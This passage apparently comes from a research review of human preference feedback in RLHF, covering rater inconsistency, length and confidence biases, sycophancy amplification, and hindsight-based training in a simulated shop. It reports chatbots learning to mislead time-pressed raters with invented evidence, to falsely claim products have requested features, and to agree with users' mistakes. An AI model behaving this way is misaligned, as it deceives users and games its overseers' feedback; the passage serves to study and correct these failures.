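The ratio is the variance of a rater's scores within a theme divided by the average variance of equally large sets drawn at random from all of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do across unrelated requests. A lower ratio counts as more consistent scoring.

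Raters with below-median ratios rated requests as 13 points more harmful than the others did. To see whether this would affect training data, the researchers simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a request was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

Both findings need some caution because requests about privacy can range from harmless to serious, and a good rater should score them differently. A rater who gave every privacy request 30 and every violent request 90 would have a ratio of zero and count as perfectly consistent, while a rater who judged each request by how dangerous it is would look inconsistent. Giving low scores to the milder requests in each theme could also raise a rater's ratio and lower their average, which might explain part of the 13-point difference.

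The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. An appendix lists 17 requests whose verdict changed when the panels included only the more consistent raters, and 11 whose verdict changed when they included only the less consistent ones. Using any smaller group of raters will change some verdicts, so a fair comparison would use a random group of the same size.

A more direct test used only three pairs of requests, which one researcher had judged equivalent. People's scores for the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points about 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing, which is hard to explain as a considered judgement.

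Inconsistency extended beyond a few careless people. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of it, so companies couldn't easily screen for it when hiring. Companies could measure it by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They don't know whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers would improve a reward model.

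### When scores and choices conflict

The way a question is asked can also change the result. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected two kinds of feedback on the same answers. Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 on its own and, separately, chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-scoring answer was also the one raters chose.

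Scores and choices didn't match in about 59% of 500 comparisons. Most of these conflicts involved a tie, such as two answers that both scored 6 although raters preferred one of them. Ties are common on a seven-point scale when raters give most answers 5 or more, and they aren't really contradictions. The two methods gave opposite results in 14% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

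Raters evidently looked for different things. In one case, raters who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other seemed dull, while raters who scored each answer separately marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Some of this conflict may come from differences between the people rather than between the two methods. The answers were short and came from Alpaca-7B, a weak model by current standards.

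Which reward model seemed better depended on whether human judges compared answers or scored them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices between answers, then used each to select Alpaca's best answers. When judges compared these answers with those of a reference model, the answers selected by the model trained on choices won 45% of the time, against 39% for those selected by the model trained on scores. When judges scored answers individually, the model trained on scores did slightly better.

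Neither method includes a question about consequences, but the two may still lead raters to notice different things. A side-by-side comparison draws attention to differences between the answers. If both answers about the deposit fail to mention that withholding rent could lead to a lawsuit, the omission won't help a rater choose between them, although it might lower each answer's score if the rater scored them separately.

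### How often raters agree

Researchers have reported agreement rates of 63%, 59% and 56% for Anthropic's data, each measured between different people. The 63% is the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters they hired. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor. They had chosen their most trusted raters mainly for writing varied and sophisticated conversations, not for agreeing with the researchers.

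The other two figures compare new raters with labels already in the dataset. PreferRead's participants matched those labels 59% of the time and Wu's participants 56%. Wu had only 1,000 choices, so the three-point gap could be due to chance. One reason to expect new raters to fall below 63% is that Anthropic's original raters wrote the messages themselves and knew what they were hoping to get, while the new raters had to work this out from the text.

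Agreement is higher in some other projects. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI paper on answering questions with a web browser, reports that raters agreed 73% of the time. These raters were mostly graduates, were paid by the hour and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing long research reports agreed on 71% of pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about art and daily life.

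| Comparison | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and its raters | 63% | Bai and colleagues |
| New raters and Anthropic's existing labels | 59% | de Langis and colleagues |
| New raters and Anthropic's existing labels | 56% | Wu |
| One rater and the majority of three others | 63% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Two experts comparing research reports | 71% | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
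| Two raters on browser-assisted answers | 73% | *WebGPT* |
| The same person three days later | 68% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so all of these figures are better than chance, some only slightly. The ten minutes per comparison may not explain the 73% on their own, because OpenAI's raters had also passed a paid trial and the questions were different. If people match their own earlier choice only about two-thirds of the time, as in the last row, two strangers can't be expected to do much better on the same kind of comparison.

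Raters who try to predict what a landlord will do in three months could easily disagree more often than raters who go by first impressions, so a high agreement rate wouldn't show that raters were thinking ahead.

### The reasons raters give

PreferRead's participants had to pick a reason for each choice from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Someone who chose an answer because it would get the tenant's deposit back would probably have picked "more helpful", and so would someone who merely liked its tone.

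Wu's participants explained their choices in their own words. In most of the examples in *Aligning to Illusions*, they praise the text, such as for giving "a clear list of steps" or enough information. Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described, not by whether they mentioned what the user might do next. Each of the 50 people gave ten explanations, so someone could count how many mentioned this. A low count would suggest that raters seldom think about consequences but wouldn't prove it, since the same experiment showed how poorly people can explain their choices a moment later.

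## Which answers win quick comparisons?

Longer, more confident and more agreeable answers tend to win comparisons, even when they are no more useful. In public voting data, length has the largest effect and formatting has a small one. Confident wording makes raters miss factual errors. Raters' preference for agreement is weak on average but strong for some kinds of question. Training on even a weak preference can make a model agree with users often.

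### Length and formatting

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. By 2024 some small models ranked surprisingly high, and the operators suspected that style was helping them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how they added style to the formula:

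$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, each $z$ is a difference in style between their answers, and each $\gamma$ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, $z$ is based on the difference in length divided by the combined length. Twenty extra tokens (pieces of words) therefore affect $z$ much more when the answers are 20 and 40 tokens long than when they are 500 and 520.

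Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally strong rival wins 56% of the time, while one that is instead one unit ahead on all three kinds of formatting wins 52%. When the operators left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists are usually longer.

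These effects were large enough to reorder the ranking. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The effect of length had barely changed by April 2025, when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* put it at 0.238. The analysis also found that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though that figure partly reflects which models write cheerfully. With the model, length and formatting controlled for, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.043 in either direction. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

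More recent votes come from Scale AI's chat application, which sometimes interrupts a conversation to ask the user to choose between two answers. In the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

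### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of confidence by varying the tone of answers. They gave five language models hidden instructions to respond, for example, "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The models then summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Raters recruited online marked whether each answer contained factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves.

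| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported about 57% as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only 9% as many in authoritative ones. The researchers found the most errors in authoritative answers, where the raters found the fewest. The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the researchers knew what they were testing and calculated each of their percentages from about 60 answers at most.

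The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes, which left little time to look anything up.

First impressions also seem to have affected judgements that should have been separate. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. Raters correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say the answers contained factual errors, even though they were no less accurate. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form an overall opinion and then judge the details to match.

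Factual errors had relatively little effect on scores, even when raters noticed them. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

### When style goes with quality

Length and confidence are often signs of a good answer. An answer that explains its reasoning is longer than one that doesn't, and more likely to be right. An answer about a deposit may be long because it warns about a lawsuit. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality, and they say it is hard to tell which causes the other.

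The coefficients from a statistical adjustment like Arena's show that voters choose longer answers, but not how often those voters are wrong. If better answers tend to be longer, subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the effect of quality. LMSYS acknowledges the problem and proposes randomised trials. Scale AI gives a similar warning about its own figures.

Deliberately changing the tone gives stronger evidence, because the same models answer the same kinds of questions and experts count the errors, which shows whether accuracy changed too. The count matters because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be false. Experts also found fewer factual errors in answers written in complex language than in those written in simple language (18.6% against 25.0%), yet raters' own estimates hardly differed. In this experiment, a rater who trusted technical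 vocabulary would have done slightly better.

At the same quality score, answers from Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than those from Llama 2 13B. Only Llama 2 had gone through RLHF, so RLHF could increase assertiveness more than quality. But the two models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with users is appropriate when they are right, but early research on preference data mostly measured agreement without checking whether they were. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen. A single feature changed an answer's chance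 of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions. Five raters without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. They usually chose the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 showed the same pattern, scoring the agreeable answer higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the correction came without an explanation, the reward model scored the agreeable answer higher 95% of the time. The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

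In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. Its judgments matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases. They applied it to Anthropic's 2022 data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset in which people in five countries chose among four answers.

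The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

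In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. When one agreed more, it won about 59% of the time in the two older datasets and 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore justified. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred disagreement in those cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who judges, what examples they see and what instructions they are given. This means a company could reduce the problem by changing how it collects comparisons.

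Favoring answers that agree with the user can cause problems later, even when the user is right. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and raters choose such an answer over a correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores every endorsement 0.2 points higher than a correction.

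If reinforcement learning then reaches the optimum of the InstructGPT formula, the new probability of each answer is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a drift penalty $\beta$ of 0.1, a lead of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of an endorsement by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The chatbot now endorses the false belief 65% of the time, a rise of 45 percentage points, even though the raters leaned towards endorsement by only five. With a stronger penalty, such as $\beta=1$, the share would rise only to 23%.

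Training amplifies good preferences in the same way. If raters had chosen the correction 55% of the time, the share of endorsements would have fallen from 20% to about 3%. Whether the share rises or falls depends on which answer raters choose more than half the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ endorses the false belief in prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here, optimal training makes endorsement more common exactly when

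$$\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big(A(x,y),\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big)>0$$

Reinforcement learning makes endorsement more common if, among the answers the chatbot would give before training, endorsements have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than corrections. When training is gentle, this happens if endorsements have a higher average score than corrections. When training is aggressive, the highest scores dominate, so a few endorsements with exceptional scores can make endorsement more common even if corrections score higher on average.

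The change also depends on how often the chatbot endorsed the belief before training. In the example, a chatbot that started by endorsing it in 0.1% of its answers would reach only 0.7%, because training would have very few endorsements to reinforce.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the average score back to the raters. Only comparisons between an endorsement $y_1$ and a correction $y_0$ matter. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes raters' choices correctly, endorsements have the higher average score exactly when

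$$E_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\text{ preferred})}{P(y_0\text{ preferred})}\right]>0$$

This condition is slightly different from endorsements winning most comparisons. Suppose an endorsement has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, but is so bad in the tenth that its chance is only 1%. Endorsements win 54% of comparisons overall, but the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preference in the other nine. The average logarithm of the odds is therefore −0.09, and corrections have the higher average score.

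Real reward models often score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, and generated 64 responses endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts and the corrections a higher average score on the rest.

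These scores predicted the effect of stronger selection. The researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers to each prompt, as Meta did for Llama 2. As they chose from larger sets, endorsement became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

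The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and companies' own reward models may differ from public ones. Replacing the raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a judge whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values led to 3 percentage points more unwarranted agreement. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random increased unwarranted agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

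One remedy is to subtract points for endorsing a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents an increase. In the example, that penalty is 0.2 points, which returns the chatbot to 20%. They did not test it. It also works only if developers can tell which beliefs are false. A program might recognise a mistake about television screens, but nobody yet knows whether a tenant is wrong to believe that the landlord won't sue.

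### Training against raters who are short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF changed people's ability to spot wrong answers. They used two tasks with known solutions:

- **Reading comprehension.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read in full.
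- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of the Python language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own.

The researchers trained small models with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

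RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but raters approved of their answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. Raters also made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Raters' judgements that were wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
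| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the first reward model, raters on the reading task ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Raters were still trying after RLHF. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after it, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Correct judgements also earned more money than wrong ones, $3 against $1.50 on the reading task. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of raters made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

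Wrong answers were harder to catch after RLHF. Before, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. RLHF made the arguments more consistent and the model's invented evidence more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. Faulty programs became more tangled, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code, and the programs often passed every test the raters wrote.

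All raters on a task had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem was due to haste. But the correct answers to the reading questions came from people who worked without one, so more time would probably have helped.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the study's code. They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model never saw the passage. The trained model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could increase its reward only by sounding correct. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

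Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model and a reward model that could both process the whole passage. They also had the model reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the reward still didn't rise while accuracy fell. They ran this test for only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the experiment with human raters.

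Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check everything either. However, the original paper doesn't mention this design choice, and a company would normally make sure its model could read the question. Wen's raters did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that training can make errors more convincing, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does so whenever raters are in a hurry.

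The flawed set-up does resemble one real situation, where neither the chatbot nor the rater can know the answer. When a tenant asks whether the landlord will give in, for example, training can reward a prediction for being convincing but not for being correct.

### Which preferences depend on the time horizon?

Raters could correct many of these mistakes without learning what later happened to the user. The passage already contained the right answer to each of Wen's reading questions, and the claims that Hosking's raters misjudged were already true or false when they read them. The television, likewise, already lacked an 8K screen.

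Length and formatting are mostly presentation too. A padded answer wastes a few minutes of the user's time, and most users will notice. Padding does more harm when it pushes a warning towards the end of the answer, where raters often stop reading.

Agreement is different when the user asks about a plan instead of a fact. Suppose the tenant writes that withholding the rent is only fair after the way the landlord has behaved. An answer that agrees will please the tenant today but may lead to a lawsuit in three months, and even a careful rater may sympathise with the tenant. Confident predictions raise the same problem. "Your landlord will back down" sounds more helpful than "your landlord might sue", but nobody can tell which is right until later.

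Such cases resemble the moral and personal claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, on which Chatbot Arena voters most favoured unwarranted agreement. Those voters' preference for agreement grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. In Anthropic's data it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9, so hired raters may have been more careful when a mistake could matter. However, the grader judged only whether the user's claim was valid, and these datasets can't show how many of the agreeable answers led to harm.

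## What happens when raters learn how the advice turned out?

People rate misleading advice much lower once they learn how it turned out, and chatbots trained on these later ratings mislead people less. The most direct evidence comes from a simulated shop, where Liang and colleagues collected ratings before and after customers found out what they had bought. These customers learned immediately whether the advice was right, but tests with slower or less certain outcomes have given more mixed results.

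### A shop where only the chatbot knows the products

Each scenario has three products of the same kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. Each product has a price and eight features, each of which is present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot sees all of this. The customer needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to ask the chatbot which products have it. The customer then buys one of the three products or none.

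Liang and colleagues score the result by the rule from the television example. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1. In one scenario, two televisions had 8K screens and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Buying the more expensive one scores 0.77, which is the lower price divided by the higher one.

During training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two different stores, made its decisions, and then chose the store whose service it rated more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these choices for the shopping task and 11,000 for each of two similar tasks, about restaurants and online courses. For each task, they used 10,000 choices for training and 1,000 for validation.

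The labels came in three versions. For immediate feedback, the customer chose a store without learning anything more about the products. With *partial hindsight*, it first learned part of the outcome, such as whether its purchase had the required feature. With *oracle hindsight*, it first received all the information, including what it had missed by not buying something else.

### Higher ratings, worse purchases

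As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B, a small model, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | Labels | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement learning | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
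| Reinforcement learning | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. They were almost perfectly satisfied when they bought it. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern with a different model, Llama-3-8B.

Immediate feedback did more harm with reinforcement learning than with direct preference optimisation. This is probably because reinforcement learning has the chatbot generate new answers and reinforces those the reward model scores highly, while direct preference optimisation uses only answers already in the dataset.

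The customer judged whole conversations in every version, not single answers. That didn't protect it from being misled, because nothing in the conversations showed that the claims were false.

Partial hindsight can also miss bad advice, because it shows how a person's choice turned out but not how the alternatives would have. In one scenario, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the dishwashers had them, at 950 and 770 dollars. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and called it the only option that met the requirement. The customer bought it and got the right racks, so partial hindsight would reveal nothing wrong, although the customer had overpaid by 180 dollars. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper machine. Outside a simulation, people usually have only partial hindsight.

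### What the chatbots learned to claim

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested the models trained on immediate feedback in 3,600 scenarios that controlled what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information either way, the rate of this claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

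The model still seems to have had the information about the products, but it reported that information less faithfully. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims matched those beliefs less closely than before.

They also measured how much utility customers lost with different kinds of misleading language. Before training, statements that were literally true but misleading were associated with a loss of 0.49, and unsupported claims with a loss of 0.58. After training, the loss from misleading truths had grown to 0.89, while the loss from unsupported claims had hardly changed. A rater with time to check every fact could still approve a misleading truth, because the facts are correct and the customer doesn't find out it was misleading until the product arrives.

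### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight, with 200 people recruited online. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used one chatbot and ten used the other.

The conversations were scripted. At each step, participants could ask about the feature they needed, ask about the price or say they were ready to decide, and they received an answer the chatbot had generated in advance. After deciding, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers received no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues count returns as regret.

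| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight satisfaction | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most relevant to ordinary preference data. With about 100 people per chatbot, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, so immediate ratings did not reveal that one chatbot was far worse than the other. Even among people who used the misleading chatbot, those who rated it highly had not made noticeably better purchases. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, immediate satisfaction did correlate with utility.

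The fall in hindsight ratings is less surprising, since the participants had just learned that they had bought the wrong thing. The more useful finding is that participants at first liked the honest chatbot about as much as the other one, so training on hindsight barely reduced initial satisfaction. Results from simulated customers had suggested a much larger reduction.

These 200 people tested the finished chatbots, but a model supplied the labels that trained them. The evidence for using the model's labels comes from a separate check, in which 30 people judged each of ten training scenarios. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. With only ten scenarios, however, a judge that agreed with the majority three-quarters of the time would still match it on all ten about 6% of the time. Taking the majority of 30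 people also hides how much individuals disagreed.

### Effects outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also gave the shop-trained models standard tests of truthfulness, without any further training. On TruthfulQA, which asks models to choose between a true answer and a common falsehood, the version trained with hindsight did better than the one trained on immediate feedback. HaluEval asks whether a given text contains made-up information, and TrustLLM covers several kinds of trustworthiness. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

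| Test | Before shop training | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM, hallucination (average) | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM, sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

The sycophancy score measures how far a model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes, and the differences in that score are too small to mean much. The hallucination results are more convincing because they point in the same direction across several tasks, but HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so even the best score is only modestly better than guessing. Training a chatbot to sell televisions honestly may make it slightly more truthful elsewhere, but none of these tests measures whether it would give better advice about a dispute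 with a landlord.

### Why a simulated outcome can be enough

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be unethical. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can replace real ones, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulation.

Suppose the simulator is wrong about one product in five, whatever the chatbot said. A customer who believes a false claim buys a useless television. The simulator reports it as useless 80% of the time and as a perfect purchase 20% of the time, so the false claim earns an average of

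$$0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 1=-0.6$$

The honest answer leads to no purchase and earns 0. In the earlier example, where the rater had to guess, more confident wording raised the expected value of the false claim from 0.6 to 0.9. Here no wording can raise it above −0.6. Honesty earns more as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time.

An experiment with a weaker simulator supports this. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, reinforcement learning reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated them. Both were far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

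The argument fails if the simulator has to read the answer. This is easy to avoid in a shop, where the simulator only needs to know which product the customer bought. But if the tenant asks the chatbot to write a letter to the landlord, the simulator must read the letter to predict the outcome, and a letter that merely sounds effective could fool the simulator just as it fools a rater. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a broader method with this weakness. A model reads a prompt and an answer, projects a chain of events that might follow, and generates feedback on how they would affect different groups of people. This can identify consequences that a rater would never think of, but the projection isn't independent of the answer.

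In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a model that proposed research experiments trained against such a simulator, a second model that predicted how well each experiment would work. When the predictor stayed fixed, the gap between its predictions and the real results grew sharply after 64 training steps and reached about 2.0 points of reward by step 96. Updating the predictor with results from experiments the researchers had run kept the gap below 1, and after a fourth update it fell to 0.17. A simulator that predicts how advice turns out might likewise need regular checks against what happened to real users.

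### Which cause the shop isolates

The shop experiment changes only one of the four possible causes of short-sighted feedback, the lack of follow-up. Raters compared the same kinds of conversation in every version, and the model that produced the training labels was not paid and had no deadline, so the improvement must come from the information the rater had about outcomes.

More time wouldn't have helped these raters, because they had nowhere to look up the products. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit a careful rater with a search engine could have gotten without hindsight. It also doesn't separate the effect of learning about the future from that of learning a hidden fact, since a rater who saw the product list in advance would presumably have made the same choice as one who saw the outcome.

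Follow-up might also teach raters to distrust certain kinds of answer in future. The study couldn't test this, because each participant took part only once.

### When the outcome is uncertain

Reckless advice about a landlord sometimes works, whereas in the shop a false claim about a feature always led to a worse outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withholding the rent gains the tenant 1 unit of utility nine times out of ten and loses the tenant 20 the tenth time, when the landlord sues. The average is −1.1, so a cautious answer worth 0 is better.

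Now suppose that each rater sees one outcome and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters who see the plan succeed prefer it 73% of the time, and those who see the lawsuit almost never do. Overall, the reckless answer wins

$$0.9\times\sigma(1)+0.1\times\sigma(-20)\approx 66\%$$

of comparisons. A rater who knew the odds and made no prediction errors would choose it only 25% of the time. Hindsight makes the label worse here, because each label can record that a plan failed but not how badly. Showing every rater a representative set of possible outcomes, including the lawsuit, would avoid the problem, but the simulator would then have to get the probabilities roughly right.

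The simulation would also have to predict what the user does with the advice. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it can. In the study, language models played students with a particular misconception and received feedback that either addressed the misconception or didn't. The models reacted almost identically to both. Stronger models tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again from scratch. A simulated tenant who knows too much law might similarly ignore illegal advice that a real tenant would follow, so the harm wouldn't appear in the simulation.

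Even a reasonable simulation may add little if the judge can already guess the result. *Augur* (2026) tested this by having models judge 50 product and policy decisions, with and without a simulation of how people would react. The simulation missed the researchers' preset target of an improvement of at least six percentage points. It helped most when the description of the decision offered few clues to the result. This fits the shop results, where customers knew nothing about the features and had the most to learn.

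Some studies instead ask raters to think further ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked replies after imagining that the person followed the advice for several months. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) had raters rank advice once by what the person would most want now and once by what would help them make progress. The second ranking can favour an answer that is less comforting but more useful. Both methods still depend on raters' forecasts, which a persuasive answer can distort.

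### When the outcome is real but distant

Real outcomes remove the need for a simulator, but they may provide very little information about any one answer. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model on real conversations to predict what users would do after each reply, including whether they would return on a later day. They used its predictions to choose between candidate replies.

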